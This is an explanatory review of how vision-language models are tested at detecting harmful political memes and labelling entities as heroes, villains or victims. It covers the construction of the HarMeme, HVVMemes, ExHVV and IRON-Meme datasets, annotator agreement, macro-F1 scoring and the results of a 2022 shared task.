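# Vision-language models that detect and explain harmful political memes: how they are tested and what the tests show

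## What are models asked to say about a political meme?

Political memes are images overlaid with short text, which people share online to comment on politicians, parties, governments and social groups. Most are jokes, but people also use some to attack a person or group, or to seek sympathy for someone. Since about 2019, computer scientists have collected these memes into datasets, had people label them, and tested whether software assigns the same labels. Recent studies test vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text.

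In some datasets, the model gives the whole meme a label, such as "harmful". In others, it has to say whether the meme portrays each person or group in it as a villain, a hero, a victim, or none of these.

### Memes, templates and entities

Media scholars use "meme" in a wide sense. *Detecting the Role of an Entity in Harmful Memes* (Nandi, Alam and Nakov, 2022) cites Limor Shifman's definition of a meme as a group of digital items that share content, form or stance, and that many users circulate, imitate or transform. Dataset builders use the word for one such item, a single image with text on it.

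Much of the resemblance between related memes comes from templates, which are reusable formats with conventional uses. In Drakeposting, the rapper Drake turns away from one thing in the upper panel and approves of another in the lower. In Distracted Boyfriend, a man out with his girlfriend looks back at another woman. Meme makers keep the picture and add new captions. *Large Vision-Language Models for Knowledge-Grounded Data Annotation of Memes* (2025) therefore describes a meme by the element it shares with related memes and the new element that sets it apart. A template's usual meaning helps readers interpret a meme but doesn't determine what it means. For *IRON-Meme*, Bollici, de Giorgis and colleagues (2026) collected 1,110 political memes built on 348 templates, and they stress that people constantly repurpose templates, invert them or use them ironically.

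An entity is anything a meme refers to that can be portrayed: a person, group, organisation or country, or sometimes a thing such as a face mask. Entities need not appear in the text. Nandi and colleagues show a meme in which the Indian actor Salman Khan is pictured but not mentioned in the text, so a system that reads only the text cannot identify him.

### From fused encoders to vision-language models

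Most systems of 2021 and 2022 processed the picture and the words separately and then joined the results. *MOMENTA* (Pramanick, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) describes an elaborate one. Character-recognition software first extracts the text from the image. Encoders, which are networks that turn an input into a list of numbers, then convert the image into 512 numbers and the text into another 512. Other software detects faces and objects and looks up what the image seems to show ("Joe Biden", "political campaigning"), and more encoders turn those findings into numbers. The system weights the lists, merges them and passes the result to a classifier, which picks one of the labels it learned in training.

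Designers could combine a meme's image and text at different points. In early fusion, as Nandi and colleagues explain, one predictor receives features from both. In late fusion, separate predictors classify the image and the text, and the system averages their results or takes a vote. Late fusion can therefore miss harm that comes from the combination. Pramanick and colleagues show a meme about Donald Trump whose picture and words are each harmless alone but very harmful together. If the predictors correctly classified each part as harmless, the system would wrongly classify the whole meme as harmless.

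A VLM converts the image into visual tokens, the same kind of unit as the word fragments a language model processes. A large language model then processes the visual and text tokens together, according to *Beyond Hate* (2026). Some of the 2022 systems already fed image regions and words into a single network, so the larger practical change is in the output. A fusion classifier can only choose among the labels in its training data, and a new question requires new labelled examples and more training. A VLM takes the question in words, so researchers can test it zero-shot, from instructions alone, and can also ask for reasons.

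A model that can answer freely may use words that match no label, which is a small problem for scoring. Bollici and colleagues give every model the same list of permitted labels and count any other answer as wrong.

### Hateful, harmful, propagandistic, or unkind to whom?

Four questions about memes often run together in this literature, and a model can answer one correctly while having no answer to the others.

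The narrowest question is whether a meme is hateful. *Detecting Harmful Memes and Their Targets* (Pramanick, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) reserves "hateful" for offensive content that targets an entity because of attributes such as gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality or sexual orientation. Under its definitions, a meme that mocks or bullies on other grounds is offensive but not hateful.

The same researchers, who built the HarMeme dataset of COVID-19 memes, define a harmful meme more broadly, as an image with embedded text that could harm an individual, an organisation, a community or society at large. Their list of harms includes mental abuse, defamation, psycho-physiological injury, emotional disturbance, and damage to property or public image. They count every hateful or offensive meme as harmful, along with many that are neither. One of their examples compares CNN, ABC and other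 American news media to China, implying that these outlets censor. The meme could damage the outlets' reputation, even though it doesn't bully anyone or attack anyone's ethnicity or religion.

This definition is based on a meme's potential to cause harm, but annotators were told to count a meme as harmful only if it aimed, openly or implicitly, to cause harm. The two criteria can lead to different labels, because a careless joke can hurt people without being meant to, and a malicious meme can fail to hurt anyone. The label does not record which criterion an annotator had in mind.

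The category also includes much ordinary political ridicule, because the instructions count mocking a person or an idea as a subtle form of harm. When Pramanick and colleagues extended the work to US politics in *MOMENTA*, they described one meme as somewhat harmful to Joe Biden "in the context of an election", though arguably neither hateful nor offensive. Annotators put 1,745 of the 3,552 memes in that collection into one of the two harmful grades. That share is a poor guide to memes in general, because the researchers had searched for potentially harmful ones, but it does indicate a low threshold for harm. Labelling a meme "harmful" therefore falls well short of saying that a platform should remove it. The definition has nonetheless become standard, and *Detecting and Understanding Harmful Memes* (2022), a survey of the field, uses nearly the same one.

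Propaganda usually means communication designed to move people's opinions or actions towards an end its makers chose beforehand. Meme researchers rarely ask models to judge that design, which would require knowledge of the makers. They ask which propaganda techniques a meme uses, meaning named rhetorical devices such as name-calling or appeal to fear. Nandi and colleagues mention a dataset with 22 of them. These techniques can serve true messages and good causes as well as false and bad ones. A public-health poster, for example, may appeal to fear. Pramanick and colleagues note that the early work on propaganda in memes did not address harmfulness as such.

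Finally, a model labeling portrayal gives a separate answer for each entity. If a meme calls a senator a crook and expresses pity for the taxpayers, the model gives one answer for the senator and another for the taxpayers. The other schemes can only describe the meme as a whole or name its target.

### Villain, hero and victim

In *Findings of the CONSTRAINT 2022 Shared Task*, Sharma, Suresh and colleagues (2022) extended the role labels to memes. A shared task is an open competition in which teams run their systems on the same data. The dataset, HVVMemes, contains about 7,000 memes on COVID-19 and US politics. Three annotators gave each entity a role, and a consolidator settled disputes. A hero is an entity that the meme presents positively and glorifies for its actions. A villain is one that it presents negatively, for instance by association with cruelty or hypocrisy. A victim is one that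 it presents as suffering from someone else's actions. Everything else is "other", which covers neutral mentions and, under the annotation guidelines, ambiguous memes and entities open to several readings.

Annotators had to judge from the perspective of the meme's author, so they had to label a politician a villain if the meme's praise of that politician was clearly ironic.

Annotators can apply the villain label whether a meme's accusation is true or false. None of the eight guidelines that Sharma and colleagues print tells them to check whether an accusation is correct. One of the sample memes mocks Jill Stein and the Green Party for allegedly taking bribes from the rich, and Stein is a villain in that meme whether or not the allegation is true. The label is therefore not equivalent to slander, which involves a false statement. The other two labels don't exactly match praise and exploitation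 either, though praise is the closest match of the three.

A hero label means that a meme portrays someone favourably, but the meme's author may be glorifying one politician mainly to belittle another.

"Victim" is the most misleading label, because researchers use it in at least three ways. In HVVMemes, it means that the meme shows the entity as wronged. *What do you MEME?* (Sharma, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022), which adds written explanations to that dataset, opens with a meme in which the Democratic Party is labelled a victim because the meme shows Trump falsely accusing it of inventing the coronavirus as a hoax. The meme doesn't show anyone exploiting the party, and the label doesn't imply that anyone wronged it in reality. *Entity Framing and Role Portrayal in the News* (2025), a labelling scheme for news articles, uses "exploited" for people used for others' gain, "scapegoat" for those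 who take unjust blame, and "victim" for those who suffer physical or economic harm. In *DISARM* (2022), the victim is whoever the meme attacks. A politician whom a meme vilifies is therefore a victim in DISARM but a villain in HVVMemes, so anyone comparing results across the two has to convert the labels first.

The scheme also has gaps because its roles are moral ones, and many memes portray their target as stupid, ugly or a failure but not as wicked. Bollici and colleagues add six roles: sage and fool, charmer and monster, winner and loser. They also label viewpoint, which is whether the meme presents an identity as the author's own side (the ingroup) or the opposing side (the outgroup). In their example, a climate-change denier asks a question about past climate, and a climate activist, drawn as the blank-faced grey figure of the NPC template, cannot answer. The denier is an ingroup sage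 and the activist is an outgroup fool. An annotator with only hero, villain and victim to describe them would have to stretch a label or choose "other".

### From pixels to an explanation

One sample meme in HVVMemes compares Abraham Lincoln, John F. Kennedy and Barack Obama with Donald Trump. Sharma and colleagues say it presents the first three as heroes and Trump as a villain.

To get there, a VLM has to read the text in the image and connect the faces with names. The shared task made this easier by giving each system the list of entities along with the meme, so the system only had to assign the roles. The model also has to work out from the words and layout that the meme draws a contrast between the four men, and whom the contrast favors. Their appearing together isn't enough to show this, since a caption could just as well place Trump at the head of a line of great presidents. It also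 helps to know that Lincoln's name stands for presidential greatness in American politics, because a meme's author can leave that unsaid.

The model labels Lincoln, Kennedy and Obama each as a hero and Trump as a villain. Its score depends on whether these labels match the gold labels, which are the annotators' final answers.

Where a dataset also requires reasons, the model adds a sentence for each entity. The guidelines in *What do you MEME?* suggest a fixed order: the entity, then an action or abstract phrase, then a description, all from the author's perspective. For Trump, such a sentence might read "Donald Trump is portrayed as unworthy of the office that earlier presidents honoured." Without the words "is portrayed as", the model would be giving its own opinion of Trump, which is not part of the task.

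### Counting right answers

Accuracy, the share of entities that get the right role, is a poor measure here because the roles are so unequal in number. Nandi and colleagues count 2,433 entities in the HVVMemes test set, of which 1,917 are "other". A program that always answers "other" is therefore right 78.8% of the time.

Precision and recall expose the trick. For any one role, say hero, precision is the share of the system's "hero" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the actual heroes that it found. The F1 score combines them:

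F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. One system that Nandi and colleagues trained had a precision of 0.33 and a recall of 0.21 on heroes, which gave it an F1 of 0.26 for that role. The test set has 52 heroes, so these figures are consistent with a system that answered "hero" 33 times and was right 11 times.

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all roles, with equal weight for each however rare it is. For the program that always answers "other", it comes out like this:

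| Role | Entities in test set | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 52 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Villain | 350 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Victim | 114 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 1,917 | 0.788 | 1.000 | 0.881 |
| Average (macro-F1) | | | | 0.220 |

A program that always answers "other" never predicts "hero", "villain" or "victim", so its precision on those roles is undefined and by convention counts as zero. Nandi and colleagues report the same baseline, with an accuracy of 0.79 and a macro-F1 of 0.22, or 22 on the 0–100 scale that many papers use. The shared-task paper by Sharma and colleagues lists smaller test counts: 49 heroes, 273 villains, 95 victims and 667 others. On those counts, the program would get 61.5% accuracy and a macro-F1 of about 19. But Sharma and colleagues treat the counts as numbers of memes, and the competition scored entities, so 22 is the baseline to compare systems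 with.

Accuracy and macro-F1 can rank systems in opposite order. The system that correctly identified 11 heroes had an accuracy of 0.76, slightly worse than ignoring the memes, but a macro-F1 of 0.46, more than twice the floor. The problem persists with VLMs. *ArPoMeme* (2026), a dataset of Arabic political memes, includes a test of whether VLMs can spot a call to action. AIN reached an accuracy of 0.916 without correctly identifying any. Only about 3% of the test memes contain such a call, judging from the results of another model that apparently answered "yes" every time, so always answering "no" would have been more accurate than AIN.

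Because macro-F1 weights every label equally, a handful of rare cases can move the whole score. If the system above had found five more of the 52 heroes, changing only five of its 2,433 answers, its macro-F1 would have risen by more than two points. *IRON-Meme* also uses macro-F1 as its main measure, and its identity label "authoritarian", with one example, counts as much in the average as "women", with 290. A gap of a point or two between models on these datasets may result from very few memes.

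## How are role-labelled meme datasets built?

Most role-labelled political memes come from two 2021 collections, one about COVID-19 and one about US politics. Researchers have since relabelled these memes by role, added written explanations, and reused some in a new dataset with more roles. The first team found memes by searching Google, so its search phrases still affect which memes researchers use to test models.

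### Finding the memes

Pramanick and colleagues found most of HarMeme, the COVID-19 collection, by searching Google Images for phrases such as "Wuhan Virus Memes", "Work From Home Memes" and "Trump Not Wearing Mask Memes", and took the rest from public Instagram groups. They downloaded 5,027 images and removed 1,483 duplicates, which left 3,544 memes. All of these had circulated online, whereas Facebook's earlier Hateful Memes Challenge used artificial memes made to resemble real ones.

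The team rejected memes whose text was unreadable or not entirely in English, memes with only a picture or only words, and memes containing cartoons. They excluded cartoons because they can be hard for AI systems to analyse. This removes a good deal of political humour, such as memes with the grey NPC figure, which is a drawing, so a model's score on the dataset doesn't measure how well it handles drawn memes.

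In the same year, Pramanick and colleagues built the US politics collection, Harm-P, in much the same way. They searched for phrases such as "Presidential debate memes" and "Election-2020 vote counting memes" and added memes from public pages on Reddit, Facebook and Instagram, for a total of 3,552. They kept harmless memes about the same politicians and parties so that models could not judge a meme by a name alone. This was a risk in HarMeme, where many memes show Donald Trump and most of those are labelled harmful. *Read as You See* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a dataset used in its tests, where memes tended to be labelled harmful if they could damage Trump's image.

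### Labelling harm and its target

Both collections had 15 annotators, all linguists or researchers in language technology. They worked in five groups of three, and each group labelled a fifth of the memes. For HarMeme, annotators spent an average of about eight and a half minutes on each meme.

Annotators first graded how harmful each meme was. If it was harmful, they chose the type of target: an individual, an organisation, a community, or society as a whole. The society type was for memes that promote conspiracies or hate crimes. When a meme attacked several targets, annotators had to use their own judgement to pick one type.

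| Label | HarMeme (COVID-19) | Harm-P (US politics) |
|---|---|---|
| Very harmful | 213 | 258 |
| Partially harmful | 1,036 | 1,487 |
| Harmless | 2,295 | 1,807 |
| Target: individual | 582 | 963 |
| Target: organisation | 75 | 536 |
| Target: community | 327 | 125 |
| Target: society | 265 | 82 |

The targets differ by topic, as one would expect. In the COVID-19 memes aimed at a community, the most distinctive words are "China", "Chinese", "virus" and "Wuhan". In the politics memes aimed at an organisation, they are party names. The target counts for Harm-P add up to 1,706, 39 fewer than its harmful memes, and the paper doesn't explain the gap.

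To measure agreement, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators agree on 80% of memes and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

In a training round on 100 memes from each collection, the annotators' average kappa for harm was only 0.24 on the COVID-19 memes and 0.27 on the politics memes, even though they had read and discussed the guidelines. They then talked through their disagreements and labelled the same memes again, and kappa rose to 0.70 and 0.71. This second result is weak evidence about the definition of harm, because the annotators had just discussed the answers. The main round is better evidence because most of its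 memes were new to them. Before anyone settled the remaining disagreements in that round, kappa for harm was 0.68 on both collections, and kappa for the type of target was 0.78 on the COVID-19 memes and 0.79 on the politics memes.

So with training, a group of specialists could apply a shared definition of harm fairly consistently. HarMeme includes a rare check of whether other people would apply it the same way. Pramanick and colleagues hired a different set of experts to label the 354 test memes. When choosing between harmful and harmless, these experts matched the gold labels 91% of the time. With the three grades, their accuracy was 86%, but their macro-F1 was only 65. The test set has only 21 very harmful memes, so a few disagreements about them are enough to lower the macro-F1. Even so, the distinction between "partially" and "very" harmful looks much less reliable than the one between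 harmful and harmless.

For the gold label, the researchers took the majority answer. If all three annotators gave different answers, another person helped to decide.

### From whole memes to entities

A target label such as "individual" doesn't identify the person or include anyone the meme praises or pities. HVVMemes adds this information. To build it, Sharma and colleagues had three annotators relabel all 3,552 politics memes and 3,381 of the COVID-19 memes, with a consolidator to help resolve disagreements.

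The annotators started from a list of entities that software had extracted. They could correct the list, and the researchers encouraged them to add entities that appeared only in the picture. Notes helped them treat names consistently, for example by explaining that "Putin" should become "Vladimir Putin" and that "Corona" sometimes meant the beer. The annotators agreed closely on which entities a meme refers to, with agreement as high as 0.98. They then gave each entity one of the four roles.

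The first guideline is that annotators should label roles from the perspective of the meme's author and set aside their own politics, so that the label describes the meme. Under this rule, a Trump supporter and a Trump opponent should both label Trump a "villain" in a meme that attacks him, even if the supporter thinks the attack is unfair. Without the rule, they could understand the meme equally well and still choose different labels.

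Annotators also had to infer the author's view mostly from the meme itself, because an image search returns a picture without the author's other posts or the replies. Some memes don't make that view clear. A picture of a president dressed as a Roman emperor may be mockery in one forum and homage in another, and the person who posted it may not have made it. Bollici and colleagues allowed for this in IRON-Meme by including the perspective of whoever spreads the meme in their definition of the ingroup.

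The other guidelines deal with uncertainty. Annotators had to look up a meme's background before labelling it, and were not to assume that a meme assigns any particular role to a person it quotes. The label "other" covers both unclear portrayals and passing mentions, so a model that answers "villain" for an entity whose role is disputed loses the same credit as one that answers "villain" for an entity mentioned only in passing.

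The table gives the resulting counts, along with those of ExHVV, the later dataset with explanations.

| Role | HVVMemes, COVID-19 | HVVMemes, US politics | HVVMemes, total | ExHVV, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 200 | 288 | 488 | 566 |
| Villain | 747 | 1,641 | 2,388 | 3,004 |
| Victim | 407 | 544 | 951 | 1,110 |
| Other | 3,065 | 3,242 | 6,307 | not included |

Sharma and colleagues label the HVVMemes columns "referenced entities", but the figures in them, like their test counts, are probably numbers of memes, since none exceeds the number of memes in its part of the dataset. If so, a meme with three villains counts only once.

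### How often did the annotators agree?

Kappa works well when every annotator gives one label to the same list of items. In HVVMemes, annotators could name different entities, or name the same one in different ways, so the researchers devised a simpler score for each role:

a = (memes in which at least two annotators give the role to the same entity) / (memes in which at least one annotator gives the role to any entity)

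Here is an invented example for the role of victim, with five memes and three annotators.

| Meme | Annotator A | Annotator B | Annotator C | Anyone named a victim? | Two agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | taxpayers | taxpayers | none | yes | yes |
| 2 | women | none | none | yes | no |
| 3 | none | none | none | no | not counted |
| 4 | the poor, minorities | the poor | women | yes | yes |
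| 5 | Democrats | Republicans | none | yes | no |

Someone named a victim in four memes, and two annotators named the same one in two of them, so a = 2/4 = 0.50.

The score can understate or overstate agreement. Meme 3 earns nothing, although all three annotators agreed that it has no victim. Meme 4 earns full credit, although the annotators also named victims that nobody else did. Unlike the kappas for HarMeme and Harm-P, the score doesn't correct for chance, so it can't be compared directly with them.

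Annotators worked on a trial batch of 250 memes, received feedback and more detailed guidelines, and then labelled the whole dataset. Sharma and colleagues report annotator agreement for the trial, the full annotation, and after consolidation.

| Role | Trial | COVID-19, before consolidation | COVID-19, after | US politics, before consolidation | US politics, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
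| Villain | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Victim | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Other | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.88 |

Agreement between annotators was low before consolidation. When at least one annotator saw a victim in a politics meme, two annotators named the same victim only 24% of the time. For villains, the figure was 55%. A likely reason is that memes tend to show or name the people they attack but often leave the wronged party implicit. If a meme calls a senator a crook, one annotator may list taxpayers as victims, another may list voters, and a third may list no one.

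Agreement on heroes was lower in the full annotation than in the trial, despite the extra training. This may be due to chance, since at the rate found in the full dataset, only about 18 of 250 memes would include a hero.

After consolidation, agreement on villains in the politics memes rose from 0.55 to 0.73, and on victims from 0.24 to 0.43. The rise shows that consolidation reduced disagreement, as intended, but the higher scores are weak evidence that people independently see the same roles, because the annotators' answers were no longer independent. Agreement would rise by the same amount whether annotators changed their minds because someone pointed out a reference they had missed or because they deferred to the consolidator. Consolidation may well have made the labels more accurate, but showing this would require new annotators, like the second set of experts who labelled HarMeme's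 test memes.

The earlier scores give the better estimate of how far people agree when they see a meme on their own. Even at the later score for victims, more than half of the relevant politics memes have no victim that two annotators agree on. For those memes, the gold label presumably reflects the consolidator's view.

Annotators can agree more when the question is narrower. *HarmTrace* (2026) presents Meme3W, a dataset of 10,662 memes taken from HarMeme and three other collections. Annotators identified whom each harmful meme attacks and marked the words and the part of the picture that show it. Before adjudication, kappa was 0.91 for the category of target, and agreement on the specific target was 0.81 after different names for the same target were merged. Annotators did not have to look for heroes or implied victims, and the categories cover group background, gender, religion and caste,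 and health, so the task avoids much of the difficulty of political role labelling.

### Adding explanations

Sharma and colleagues built ExHVV by adding explanations to HVVMemes for 4,680 heroes, villains and victims in about 3,000 memes. They left out entities labelled "other" because they considered those cases either ambiguous or in need of a different kind of explanation. ExHVV therefore doesn't test whether a model can recognise that a meme portrays an entity in none of the three roles.

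Two trained annotators wrote the explanations. They practised on 20 memes with 125 entities and got feedback from a consolidator. They then annotated the test set and divided the remaining memes equally between them, so most of the training explanations seem to have just one author each. The consolidator decided ambiguous cases.

Under the ten guidelines, which also cover the author's perspective and suggest a sentence order, each explanation should deal with one entity and rely on the meme's content. Annotators were to put opinions in reported speech and facts in the present tense. They also received a list of verbs to keep the sentences consistent, although another guideline was to vary their vocabulary.

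Two reference explanations for the same entity can differ a great deal. In one test meme, the hero is "Hajia Farouq Sadiya". One annotator wrote that the meme portrays her as a dedicated politician, and the other wrote that it praises her efforts in distributing "palliative medicine". She is probably Sadiya Umar Farouq, Nigeria's minister of humanitarian affairs during the pandemic. In Nigeria, "palliatives" are relief supplies such as food and cash, so the second explanation seems to misread the meme. A model that correctly wrote "relief supplies" would match neither reference closely.

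To check quality, the researchers had people rate whether each explanation was valid (no, partly or yes) and whether the two annotators' explanations differed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average scores were 0.81 for validity and 0.84 for diversity. The validity score suggests that most explanations were acceptable, but a noticeable minority were only partly valid or worse. Neither score measures whether the two annotators would have chosen the same role.

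The annotators could also change the roles, because one guideline told them to correct labels that were obviously wrong. The paper reports that the re-annotation increased the number of villains by 616, victims by 159 and heroes by 78. HVVMemes had 2,388 villains, so their number rose by 26%. Taken at face value, this would mean that the original gold labels had missed about a fifth of the villains.

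However, much of the increase may come from a change in counting. If the HVVMemes totals count memes and ExHVV counts entities, a meme that vilifies two politicians adds one villain to the first total and two to the second. The test sets support this explanation. ExHVV has 347 villains in its test set, close to the 350 entities that Nandi and colleagues counted for HVVMemes and well above the 273 in the HVVMemes paper. Assuming that both test sets use the same memes, the test set had three fewer villains, ten fewer victims and two fewer heroes after re-annotation.

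The figure of 616 is therefore poor evidence that annotators overturned many gold labels, but it isn't evidence that the labels are stable either. If annotators changed 50 villains to victims and 50 victims to villains, the totals would stay the same. The paper doesn't report how many individual labels changed, so finding out requires comparing the two datasets entity by entity.

### More roles and fewer memes

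IRON-Meme, released in October 2026, changes both the source of the memes and the labels. Bollici and colleagues began with about 37,000 images. They took 3,202 from the politics half of HVVMemes, 11,000 from MAMI (a dataset about misogyny), 2,579 from CliME (posts about climate change) and 5,141 from FigMemes (political memes from the message board 4chan). To bring the collection up to date, they took the other 15,000 from recent posts on three Reddit forums, one about climate change, one conservative and one feminist.

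They then kept only memes based on known templates. They collected 5,177 templates from Know Your Meme and Imgflip, two websites that catalogue them, and used a neural network to turn every template and meme into a list of 384 numbers. A meme passed if its list had a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 to a template's list, where 1 is the maximum. Software grouped the unmatched images into sets of near-duplicates, and the researchers checked the results by hand. This left 1,410 memes, less than 4% of the images they started with.

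The researchers used the filter to reduce ambiguity, but it would exclude most political memes that are doctored photographs, screenshots with a comment or other one-off images. IRON-Meme therefore tests models on a fairly standardised kind of meme.

For each meme in IRON-Meme, annotators chose one or more social identities and gave each a viewpoint (ingroup or outgroup) and one or more roles. The paper reports 38 identities, although its printed list has 41. They range from "women" and "Republican" to "nuclear energy advocate". Roles are assigned to identities rather than named people, so a meme about a particular senator is labelled as being about Republicans or politicians. IRON-Meme can show which groups a model identifies as a meme's targets, but unlike HVVMemes, it can't show whether the model correctly identifies the politician cast as the villain.

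The nine roles cover four dimensions.

| Dimension | Favourable or sympathetic | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Hero: well-intentioned, protects others. Victim: innocent, needs protection or rescue | Villain: evokes fear or hatred, deserves punishment |
| Intellectual | Sage: wise and well informed | Fool: ignorant, irrational or incompetent |
| Physical | Charmer: attractive, desirable | Monster: ugly or grotesque |
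| Power | Winner: successful, socially competent | Loser: lacks success, status or fulfilling relationships |

Annotators often used the extra roles. "Loser" has 257 gold labels, compared with 362 for "villain" and 46 for "hero". About 59% of the memes include negative roles. The mix of roles depends heavily on the sources. Of the 140 cases in which women are labelled "loser", 136 come from the misogyny dataset.

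The team hired three 24-year-old students: two women studying for master's degrees in social science and a man studying for a bachelor's in political science. Each labelled every meme independently over three months and earned €2,400 at €20 an hour, which works out at about five minutes per meme. In the first weeks they described identities in their own words, and the researchers merged these descriptions into a fixed list. By week six, no substantially new categories were appearing.

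The main measure of agreement is the Jaccard index, the number of labels two annotators share divided by the number of distinct labels they used in total. If one answers "villain" and the other "villain" and "loser", they share one label out of two, so the index is 0.5. The index was 0.794 for viewpoints, 0.660 for identities, 0.532 for roles, and 0.403 for the full combination of identity, viewpoint and role.

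Viewpoints look easiest by this measure, partly because there are only two of them and most of the labels are "outgroup", so annotators will often agree by chance. Identities score highest on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more annotators, at 0.694, followed by viewpoints at 0.594 and roles at 0.509. Roles come last on both measures. Bollici and colleagues suggest that annotators relied more on their own interpretations and assumptions about groups than on evidence in the meme. The paper doesn't make clear whether these figures cover all 1,410 memes or only those that remained in the final dataset. If they cover only the latter, they overstate how well the annotators agreed.

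### What happens to the memes people disagree about?

IRON-Meme keeps a label only if at least two annotators gave it. Some combination of labels met this test for 1,112 of the 1,410 memes. The researchers dropped the other 298, about one in five, because the annotators had not reached a consensus. They then excluded two more and published 1,110.

One of the dropped memes jokes that the ocean is "so hot right now". The first and third annotators both labelled it as showing a climate activist from the ingroup, but the first chose the role of sage and the third chose winner. The second labelled it as showing a climate denier as an outgroup fool. Under the rule, there was no agreement, although all three seem to have understood the joke as a dig at people who deny climate change, made by someone who doesn't. They differed over whether to label the activist or the denier, and over which favourable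 role best fitted the activist.

In another example, the consensus rule removes part of one annotator's interpretation. The meme mocks Democrats over being grateful to live in a free country. All three annotators put Democrats in the outgroup, as villains, losers or both, and the gold label combines the two roles. One annotator also labelled Republicans as an ingroup sage. Because the other two didn't mention Republicans, the gold label omits them, and a model that names them loses precision even though one annotator gave the same answer.

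Dropping memes without consensus thus removes at least two kinds of meme. Some have one clear meaning that the label scheme can express in several ways. Others probably mean different things to different people, because they are ironic, need background knowledge or look different to people on the political left and right. The paper doesn't report how many there are of each. Both kinds are likely to be harder for models, so scores on the remaining 1,110 memes are probably higher than they would be on all 1,410. Losing the second kind matters more for anyone studying political influence, since they may want to examine exactly those memes that supporters and opponents interpret in opposite ways.

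The older datasets kept more of their disputed memes, but they make it no easier to see where annotators disagreed. HarMeme and Harm-P replaced differing answers with a majority vote, and HVVMemes replaced them with a consolidated label or "other". If datasets published every annotator's answer alongside the gold label, readers could see the disagreement, and a model could get credit for any answer that a reasonable share of annotators gave.

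### Other languages and other labels

The recent dataset most similar to ExHVV is in Bengali. *Analyzing the Semantic Roles in Bangladeshi Memes*, an undergraduate thesis at Brac University in Bangladesh (Nabi, Anik and colleagues, 2026), describes 2,658 memes from public social media groups and pages. Annotators labelled entities as heroes, villains or victims. The dataset also includes notes on the local context and human-written explanations of the humour. The notes are useful because many of the memes mix Bengali with English and refer to events that a model trained mainly on English text may not know. Unlike those in ExHVV, the explanations say why a meme is funny, and they cover how a person is portrayed as part of explaining the joke.

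*Decoding Memes* (Sharma and Chakraborty, 2025) tests role classification on memes in English and on memes that mix English and Hindi. HarMeme had excluded such mixed-language text. *Decoding Memes* uses the familiar roles but does not add explanations.

Two other new datasets cover only part of the task, as they do not label heroes or villains. *BanglaMemeEvidence* (2026) collects Bengali memes about politics, entertainment, sport and education, and tests whether models can find the evidence that explains a meme. *ArPoMeme* collects Arabic memes from public Facebook pages that describe themselves as political, activist or satirical. Native speakers labelled the memes for ideology and polarisation.

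No meme dataset published by late 2026 seems to use slander, praise or exploitation as labels. The 2021 harm label is the closest to slander because its definition includes defamation. But like the villain label, it doesn't depend on whether an accusation is true. Under the HarMeme and Harm-P guidelines, a harmful meme can be based on "verified or unfounded claims". To label slander, annotators would have to identify any factual claim in each meme and check whether it is false. To label exploitation, they would need evidence of how someone had treated the people in the meme, which the meme itself can rarely provide.

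## How well do models identify who is vilified, praised or victimised?

The best current models usually recognise which side a political meme attacks. They are much less reliable at choosing the exact role, and their scores drop when they aren't told which groups to label. The first scores come from the 2022 shared task, whose systems predate today's VLMs.

### The 2022 competition

Sharma and colleagues gave the teams labelled memes for training. Nine of the 105 registered teams submitted roles for the entities in the test memes.

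| Place | What the system used | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two text networks, one image network and one that takes both, plus celebrity recognition | 58.67 |
| 2 | Another entry from the winning group | 56.01 |
| 3 | Text only | 55.24 |
| 4 | Four networks that take both image and text | 54.71 |
| 5 | Three networks that take both image and text | 48.48 |
| 6 | Another entry from the fourth-placed group | 46.18 |
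| 7 | Not described | 31.94 |
| 8 | Sentiment scores and lists of words typical of each role | 23.86 |
| 9 | One image network and one text network | 23.72 |

A program that always answers "other" gets about 22, so the last two systems had learned almost nothing useful about roles.

The winning system was an ensemble that averaged the predictions of four networks. Software first found the separate panels in memes made of several pictures, and a celebrity detector identified famous faces. DeBERTa and RoBERTa then judged each entity from the text, EfficientNetB7 judged it from the image, and ViLT used both. If the networks put the probability that the meme casts Trump as a villain at 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, the average is 0.5, so one network's poor guess has a limited effect. Sharma and colleagues thought the system's main weakness was its lack of outside knowledge beyond the names of celebrities.

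The third-placed system, by Singh, Maladry and Lefever (2022), did not use the picture. It treated each entity as a multiple-choice question with the roles as the options. It combined three language models suited to tweets or to COVID-19 text, and added clues about irony and about the sentiment a meme implies towards the entity. It scored 3.4 points below the winner, a gap that correctly identifying about ten more heroes could close.

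The text-only system had some indirect help from the pictures, so its results do not show that pictures hardly matter. The organisers' list named every entity, including people who appeared only in the picture, so the system never had to recognise a face. It could also learn how particular entities were usually portrayed. In the COVID-19 memes, Donald Trump and China are labelled "villain" about as often as "other", so either name beside hostile words is good evidence for "villain".

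The text-only system may have done well because the words and names are enough to determine most of the gold labels, or because the pictures contain a lot of useful information that the networks of 2022 could not extract. The fourth-placed system gives some support to the second explanation, since it used four image-processing networks and still finished half a point behind the text-only one. A better test would be to have people label the memes from the text and the list of entities alone. If they did nearly as well as people who saw the whole meme, the dataset would be a poor test of image understanding.

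### Entities that a system has not seen attacked

Reputation is a bigger problem when a new politician appears. *DISARM* measured this on the simpler question of whether a meme attacks a given entity. Its system searches the web for the meme's text and takes the title and first paragraph of the top result as background. It combines this with the entity's name, the meme's text and the picture, then answers yes or no.

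The researchers tested it on three groups of entities and compared it with ten other systems.

| Entities in the test | Attacked | Not attacked | DISARM, macro-F1 | Best other system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 316 | 296 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Never seen as a target in training | 27 | 94 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
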